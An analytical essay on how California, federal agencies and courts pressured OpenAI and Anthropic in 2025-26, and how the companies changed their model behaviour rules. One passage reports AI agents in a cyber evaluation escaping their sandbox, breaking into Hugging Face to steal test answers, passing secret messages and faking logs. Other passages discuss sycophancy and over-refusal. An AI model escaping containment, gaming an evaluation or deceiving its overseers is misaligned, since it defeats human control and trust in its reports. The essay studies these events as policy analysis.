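California does not appear to have penalized any company under SB 53 in 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the relevant wording in the framework was ambiguous and that it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report (Nolan, 2026). The dispute shows a weakness of holding companies to rules they write themselves, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague rule.

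A much more serious test followed in July. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards to measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on them escaped their closed environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

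At a hearing on August 10, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and only if the incident demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

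In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had hidden their actions. In late August, outside investigators reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when the official spoke. It is still debatable whether a break-in with limited financial damage shows a higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar losses.

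The July 2025 version of the bill would have come closer to covering the attack. Its definition of a reportable incident included a loss of control that caused property damage or financial loss, while the final law requires death or bodily injury. Legislators narrowed the definition in the same round of amendments that raised the revenue threshold. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and has an interest in defending it, told Mission Local he believes that bill would have covered the attack.

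Attorney General Rob Bonta had begun building an AI accountability program by February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He opened a formal investigation in August, and at the end of September his office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. The complaint's first page cites the unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes but not SB 53. Unfair-competition law lets the state rely on violations of other laws, so it could still use violations of SB 53. The safety assurances at issue were that OpenAI kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

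| | SB 53 | California's suit over the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption at the time | 700 to 800 million weekly ChatGPT users | About 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users |
| Time since ChatGPT's launch | 34 months | 47 months |
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations, then $500 million in revenue | A cyberattack by models under test |
| Instrument | Disclosure law with penalties of up to $1 million | Subpoena, then a lawsuit under older laws |
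| Behavior demanded | None directly | No uncontrolled attacks, and honest safety claims |
| Result by early December 2026 | No known penalty | No ruling |

Companies had to publish a risk framework if their revenue exceeded the threshold, but the state sued OpenAI because of an incident. OpenAI would have faced the same suit if the threshold had been $100 million or $5 billion.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state in August, before the suit, to strengthen a law it had opposed. Stigler's theory explains little here, because the rivals that would face the heavier duties are mostly Google, Meta and Anthropic, which can also afford to comply. OpenAI had a simpler motive. It had just suffered the kind of accident the law failed to cover, and it could expect legislators to act with or without its help.

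## Anthropic and the US government: customers, contracts and national security

Anthropic passed California's revenue threshold by selling mainly to businesses, which it said accounted for about 80% of its revenue in 2025. Its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of that year to $81 billion by the end of October 2026.

Anthropic does not appear to publish a regular count of Claude's users, so the available figures are outside estimates. A common estimate for early 2025 was about 19 million monthly users. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that Claude's phone app had 11.3 million daily users in early March 2026, when ChatGPT's had about 250 million.

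The federal government has put regulatory pressure on Anthropic even though Claude was not in mass use. In 2026 it barred Claude from military contracts and, for a time, ordered Anthropic to keep its two most advanced models from foreigners. Anthropic also has to meet a 2025 rule on models' political answers, which applies to every company that sells language models to federal agencies.

### The "woke AI" order

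On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, which fits Google's Gemini in early 2024. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
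- Ideological neutrality: the model does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order itself says that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. A law that told every chatbot which opinions to express would probably violate the First Amendment, but a buyer has much more freedom to choose what it buys. The political demand becomes a term about model behavior in four steps:

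1. The order told the White House budget office to write guidance, which it issued in December 2025.
2. The guidance gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures.
3. Agencies write the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable.
4. If a model breaks the terms and the vendor does not fix it in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

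A vendor can meet much of the guidance with paperwork. The guidance calls for at least a usage policy, a technical description of the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests or for the developer's standing instructions to the model. Unlike China's testing standard, the guidance doesn't set a passing score, and it applies only to chatbots the government buys.

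The two principles can conflict. An accurate answer about whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election will seem partisan to some officials. The contracting agency is the first to judge whether the model complied.

The order's effect on models is hard to detect. No agency appears to have ended a contract for a breach of the principles. Anthropic published a test of Claude's political even-handedness four months after the order, but it had been working on even-handedness before then. Because developers would rather maintain one model than two, a federal contract term could change everyone's answers. There is no good evidence that this one has.

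### What the Pentagon wanted from Claude

The order makes exceptions for national security systems, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about permitted uses, not political answers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

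Anthropic had already loosened its rules for these customers. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous germs can look like questions about weapons. Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable. But Anthropic always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

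In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

These restrictions were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon staff typed and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Accepting the Pentagon's term would therefore not by itself have changed how the model answered, although a model can also refuse a task because of its training.

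In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

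### The reasons on each side

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces act, and that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations. On this view, a supplier should not add its own limits to those the law already places on the Pentagon. The department also worried that Claude might fail during an operation. Anthropic trains each new version and could build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it.

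Two incidents increased the department's distrust. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. The second followed the January 3, 2026, operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the use of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

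In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supported the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about a system that a mission depends on.

Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy data about millions of people. Its staff could never read it all, but a model could. Anthropic also said that it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it.

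Both arguments have merit. A commander can't easily rely on a supplier that may object to a lawful mission, but a supplier that knows how its product fails has good reason not to approve a use in which a failure kills people. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another company and offered to help it switch, so the lawsuits concern the measures that went beyond changing suppliers.

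### A ban beyond the Pentagon

On the afternoon of February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. His department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

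The Pentagon agreement alone gave the government little leverage. At its maximum value it was worth $100 million a year, and Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion that February:

$100 million ÷ $14 billion = 0.7%

The ban on contractors put much more revenue at risk, because many of Anthropic's business customers also sell to the military. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company told the court that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Its annualized revenue rose more than fivefold by the end of October. However, a judge had suspended the measures covered by the San Francisco case within a month, so this growth does not show that they would have done little harm.

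Anthropic also gained consumers from the dispute. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of the ban, so some of the public evidently took Anthropic's side. The government still defended the measures in court.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the designations rest on different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

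| | District court in San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | The government-wide ban, the ban on contractors and the designation under a defense procurement law | The designation under a 2018 supply chain law |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product and so deny its function |
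| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, by two votes to one |

The two courts split largely because the laws they applied use different definitions. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the other court's reading of the narrower law. But it held that the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", and that Anthropic manipulates Claude's function whenever it trains the model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger that a constrained model could shut down during an operation.

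The courts also disagreed about motive, and definitions do not explain that disagreement. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and that Hegseth threatened a designation only after the argument became public. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin thought the email was incompatible with a real fear of sabotage. The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the measures came only after the company refused the contract term. The D.C. Circuit likewise found that the refusal, not Anthropic's views on regulation, had caused the exclusion.

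In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law covers deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on Anthropic's request by early December.

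For now, the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law stands, but civilian agencies may buy Claude. The designation bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. Hegseth's broader ban on all business with Anthropic is no longer in force. The Justice Department had already conceded in the San Francisco case that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

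### Eighteen days of export controls

While the courts considered whether Claude was too risky for the Pentagon, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the department cited national security.

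The legal basis was export control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The directive therefore covered a German engineer in Texas as well as one in Munich. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises other developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

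The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns with Anthropic's cooperation, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Customers began to regain access on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The directive had concerned who could use the models, not what the models would say or refuse.

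The two federal positions are less contradictory than they look, because a model can be powerful enough that the government wants to keep it from foreign users while its supplier attaches conditions that the Pentagon will not accept. But other parts of the government evidently trusted Anthropic more than the Pentagon did. Lin cites news reports from April that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use an earlier Mythos model.

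### Which trigger fits

| | "Woke AI" order | Pentagon dispute | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption at first action | Early federal use of chatbots | Defense and intelligence use since 2024 | Mainly business customers |
| Time since Claude's launch | 28 months | About 31 months to the demand, 35 to the ban | 39 months |
| Trigger | Political objections to some models' answers | Refusal of a contract term, and perhaps public criticism | Apparently the models' capabilities |
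| Instrument | Purchasing rules | Contract demand, then exclusion | Export control directive |
| Behavior demanded | Truthful and politically neutral answers | No supplier limits on lawful uses | None |
| Result | No known terminations | Most restrictions dropped, two kept; Pentagon exclusion in force | Access suspended for everyone, then restored |

Government adoption best explains why the Pentagon made its demand. The department had no reason to argue over Claude's terms until it wanted to use Claude widely, and it asked every AI supplier for the same freedom. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. It is harder to explain why the government responded so severely. If Lin is right, political conflict turned a failed negotiation into a government-wide ban. By the D.C. Circuit's account, Anthropic's refusal was enough to justify the exclusion it reviewed.

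The models' capability best explains the June directive, because it named only Anthropic's two most advanced models. A political motive can't be ruled out, since the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court, but a government that wanted to punish the company would probably not have lifted the controls after 18 days. The "woke AI" order grew out of a political dispute about chatbots in general, and because the government was a customer, it could turn its objections into contract terms.

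Revenue does not appear to have caused any of the three, but it did affect how Anthropic could respond. A company with $14 billion in annualized sales can give up a $100 million customer and pay for two lawsuits. A developer that earned most of its income from the Pentagon would have found refusing much harder.

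## What companies changed in their rules for model behavior

The Pentagon wanted different contract terms from Anthropic, which Anthropic could have agreed to without retraining Claude. Outside pressure changes an alignment target only when a developer changes the behavior it trains a model to have. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing their targets. OpenAI also keeps dated earlier versions of its Model Spec online, so anyone can compare the wording before and after a lawsuit or an official demand.

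### Two documents and how companies train with them

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented the first draft of the company's rules for model behavior. By February 2025 the document had grown to 63 pages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. The Model Spec contains general goals, rules, and short sample conversations with good and bad answers. Each rule has an authority level, which determines whether users can override it. For example, users can override the default of political neutrality by asking for a one-sided essay, but not a root-level rule such as the one against encouraging self-harm.

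OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it writes the Spec mainly for people, so that staff and outsiders can tell whether a behavior is intended. It trains models toward the rules, using different methods for different behaviors, and then tests the models. The Spec is usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior.

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The new text, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons for most of its principles and keeps a few absolute bans, such as the one on helping with biological weapons. It is 84 pages long and is written mainly for Claude, as Mor,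 Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Anthropic uses it to create synthetic training data and rank answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

One of the three goals at the start of OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". The document already included this wording in April 2025, before any state had sued over ChatGPT. But OpenAI says it usually revises the text because of public feedback, problems found internally, changes in its own policies, and new products. It doesn't list laws or official demands among these reasons, although its legal staff help review the document.

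### Sycophancy: a rule that already existed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. It withdrew the update four days later because the answers were too agreeable, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's Model Spec had already prohibited this behavior, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out, so the company did not need a new rule.

Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update* summarizes OpenAI's explanation that it had relied too much on short-term signs of users' approval. The company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. The usual tests looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

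Users complained and mocked the model on social media, and the press covered the story. No authority had demanded anything by then. The attorneys general sent their letter on sycophancy more than seven months later.

In September 2025, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec. In it, the company promises to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time in the app that doesn't help them. The attorneys general asked for a similar separation three months later, so their letter cannot have caused the change. A lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents had filed less than three weeks earlier might have contributed.

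OpenAI later made two changes that went beyond the document. On January 29, 2026, thirteen days after the deadline in the states' letter, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could be about 800,000 people. In March it updated another model to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Such teasers are arguably among the manipulative "dark patterns" that the states had asked for policies against, but OpenAI presented the change as an improvement in tone.

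*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study by outside researchers, tested models in the chat window that ordinary people use and found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. The updated models still behaved badly to a substantial degree. The results also differed greatly from those of automated tests through the API, which most researchers use to measure these behaviors.

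### Self-harm and delusions: retraining before rewriting

The April 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) had a section called "Do not encourage self-harm", which users could not override. It told the model to let users know they are not alone and to advise them to seek immediate help if they were in danger. The section did not mention delusions or mania.

In the October 27 version, OpenAI (2025) renamed the section "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania" and made two substantive changes:

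- The model should respond to indirect signs of danger. In a new example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, and an answer that merely lists stores is a violation.
- The model should acknowledge a user's feelings "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. If a user believes newscasters can read their thoughts, the model may take an interest in the experience but must not agree.

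A second new section, "Respect real-world ties", forbids the model from forming any relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people.

On October 3, more than three weeks before it published the new text, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 retrained to recognize distress. The release came ten days before California's governor signed the companion chatbot law, SB 243, and two months before the attorneys general demanded fewer "delusional" answers. The Raine lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and press reports about delusional users all came before the release. The lawsuit and the press reports fit the change best, since the FTC had only asked for information. OpenAI credits mental health experts and does not say what prompted the work.

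The retraining at first improved OpenAI's own test results, including the 2025 figures on difficult self-harm conversations. OpenAI now also simulates long conversations in which an artificial user reacts to the model and tries to draw out bad answers. It reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, did better on these tests than all its predecessors. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) records a statistically significant decline on self-harm for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the model it replaced. The company released it anyway because it had seen no increase in bad answers in experiments with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. Giving a rule the highest authority level evidently does not ensure that each new model follows it better than the last.

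Anthropic ran similar tests and reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1, released four months before it.

### Teenagers: new text, extra training and an age gate

OpenAI added a section for teenage users to its Model Spec in December 2025. It had prepared for this in September by separating two authority levels, which let it set rules that apply only to some users. The October text gives age as an example of a reason for such rules.

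OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles on December 18, nine days after the attorneys general's letter. Under them, the model should refuse sexualized or violent role-play with teenagers, not help them hide dangerous behavior, and encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, links the change to outside pressure. The letter alone can't explain the change, because OpenAI notes that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, and nine days would hardly have been enough for that. In September, three weeks after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI had already announced its plan to estimate users' ages.

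Age estimation began in January 2026. The system uses the age a user reports, signals from the account and the user's behavior, and in some cases verification. It chooses the teenage setting when it is unsure, according to Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens*. This caution means that some adults will get restricted answers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers, and that the system recognizes 90 of them but also misjudges 5% of the 900 adults:

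45 ÷ (90 + 45) = 33%

A third of the people in the teenage version would then be adults, even though the system is right about nearly everyone.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 18, 2026) extended the company's ban on romantic or sexualized role-play with teenagers to all romantic language. ChatGPT also may not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Teenagers get break reminders and regular signs that they are talking to an AI.

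These changes closely match legislation. California's SB 243 already required both the reminders and the disclosure for known minors, and Washington's law will restrict chatbots that imitate a romantic partner for minors. OpenAI mentions neither law and says it relied on developmental science and experts. It also had commercial reasons, because much of the new version is homework help, which could attract students and reassure their parents.

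The company trained the model on additional safety data for teenagers and added further protections. It also published its first tests of how models treat users under 18, in areas such as eating disorders, self-harm and age-restricted goods. The August models scored about the same as their predecessors, with no statistically significant differences, so the tests do not show that they treat teenagers more safely. However, the tests use especially hard cases and may miss improvements in ordinary conversations.

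### Political answers: new tests, nearly the same rules

OpenAI made its main change to the rules on political answers before the US government demanded one. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) emphasizes the freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". The Decoder described the new approach as engaging with sensitive subjects instead of defaulting to extreme caution. The revision came three weeks after President Trump took office. OpenAI denied wanting to please the new administration, citing outside feedback and its own research.

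The "woke AI" order was issued in July 2025, between the April and October versions of the text, so comparing the two could show whether it had an effect. Under both versions, the model should base factual answers on evidence, describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, and generally take no side on moral issues such as euthanasia. The October version adds one sentence to the introduction to this rule, on presenting less mainstream cultural, religious and political traditions with proper context and respect, which an administration opposed to diversity programs is unlikely to have requested.

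Anthropic's wording changed more. In its 2023 constitution, Anthropic told the model to prefer answers that discriminated least by political opinion and other characteristics. In the 2026 version, it asks Claude to be fair in the eyes of people across the political spectrum and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on contested issues. But Anthropic rewrote the whole document, so the order may not have been the reason. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a general move away from a simple list of rules.

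Both companies published tests of political bias within four months of the order:

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| Method | Five versions of a question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | The same request from a left-leaning and a right-leaning user |
| Grader | An OpenAI model looks for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, refusals, and language that dismisses or inflames the user | A Claude model judges whether both answers are equally helpful |
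| Main result | GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier OpenAI models | 95% even-handed for Claude Opus 4.1, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 |

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias. But most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of answers are political, as many as 1% of those could show bias.

Each company used its own model as the grader, and Anthropic's competitor OpenAI scored lowest of the three in the table on Anthropic's test. Both tests mainly measure symmetry, so a model could score well by writing equally persuasive essays for a true claim and a false one, although the federal order also requires truthfulness. Federal agencies may still ask for such results, which gives a company with a published test an advantage in selling to them.

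### Which pressure led to which response

| Behavior | Earlier wording | Later wording | What came before | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Flattery already prohibited | Answers must not serve revenue or wasteful time in the app (September 2025) | Users' complaints, then a private lawsuit | Model withdrawn, later new text |
| Self-harm and delusion | No encouragement of self-harm (April 2025) | Adds delusions, mania and indirect signs of danger (October 2025) | Press reports, a private lawsuit and a federal inquiry | Model retrained, then new text |
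| Teenagers | No separate section | No sexualized role-play (December 2025), no romantic language (August 2026) | A private lawsuit, official letters and new state laws | New text, extra training and an age gate |
| Political answers | Balance and evidence (April 2025) | Almost identical (October 2025) | A federal purchasing order | Published tests |

Companies changed the trained model fastest when the public could see that it behaved badly toward ordinary adults. Filters do little against flattery, which can appear in any answer, so OpenAI had to replace the model. Pressure over children more often led to age gates, because the law treats minors differently and companies must first identify them. Character.AI went furthest when it ended open-ended chat for minors. The purchasing order led to measurements, which a buyer can check most easily. These are tendencies at best, because there are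 so few changes to compare and the rules for teenagers involved all three types of response.

Most of OpenAI's changes apply worldwide, although the pressure came largely from the United States. ChatGPT for Teens began its global release the day it was announced (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*). Retraining for one country would mean maintaining a second model, while age checks and content blocks are easier to limit to one place. In 2023 OpenAI asked Italian users to confirm their age, and xAI later blocked certain images only where they are illegal. OpenAI's Model Spec allows adaptations to local law, and the company promises to disclose the significant ones.

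The order of events does not prove that officials caused any of these changes. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update without official pressure, and a company that wants to keep parents and business customers has its own reasons to prevent suicides and insults. Customers also press for changes in the opposite direction. In January 2026, a week before it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI made its default model more conversational.

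### How closely the models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec and gives several reasons. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers in other situations.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured the gap between OpenAI's Model Spec and its models' behavior. With help from AI models, they wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

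| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The share of answers that broke a rule fell from 28% for GPT-4o to 11% for GPT-5 Thinking. Part of the drop arises because Guo and Wolfe judged older models by rules written after those models were trained. There has been no clear progress since GPT-5, as the two-point differences between the newer and older models of each type are small enough to be due to chance. Most people use the faster Instant models, which still broke a rule in about one answer in six.

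The test uses simple everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, and it counts a badly formatted poem the same as a dangerous medical answer. The rates are therefore a poor measure of how often ChatGPT causes harm, but they show that a regulator who reads only the Model Spec would overestimate how well the models behave.

### Refusing too much, and telling others

A developer that fears lawsuits may make its model refuse harmless requests. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He promised to relax the restrictions.

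OpenAI's rules count some cautious answers as violations. The model must not change the subject when a user talks about suicide, or respond only with a hotline number and advice to find a therapist. For the teenage version of ChatGPT, OpenAI announced safeguards on the subject, not a ban on discussing it, although *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens* (Ortutay, 2026) describes it in its headline as a chatbot that doesn't talk about sex or suicide. If ChatGPT refused to discuss suicide with a teenager in danger, it would break the rule that it should offer support.

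Measurements suggest that outright refusal is uncommon in the areas the companies test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its newest models refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless single requests related to self-harm, and about 3% to 5% of the requests in its political test. These are the company's own figures, and they don't count answers that are technically helpful but full of warnings. In September 2025, OpenAI changed its rules so that a model should give the safe part of an answer where it can instead of refusing altogether, and in March 2026 it released an update with fewer unnecessary caveats.

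Reporting users to others is a separate risk. The April and October 2025 versions of the Model Spec both include an example in which someone is frightened by a stranger outside their home. The model should advise the user to call emergency services, but should not claim to be contacting the police itself. However, OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its own staff may refer threats against other people to the police, though not cases of self-harm. A month later, it promised that it would try to contact a suicidal teenage user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them and the danger was immediate, the authorities.

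The attorneys general later asked every company for a protocol of this kind. ChatGPT for Teens notifies parents with linked accounts in certain high-risk situations, now including signs of an eating disorder, but does not let them read private chats. A notification could save a life, but it could also discourage teenagers, particularly those afraid of a parent, from confiding in the chatbot. OpenAI has not published figures on how often either happens.
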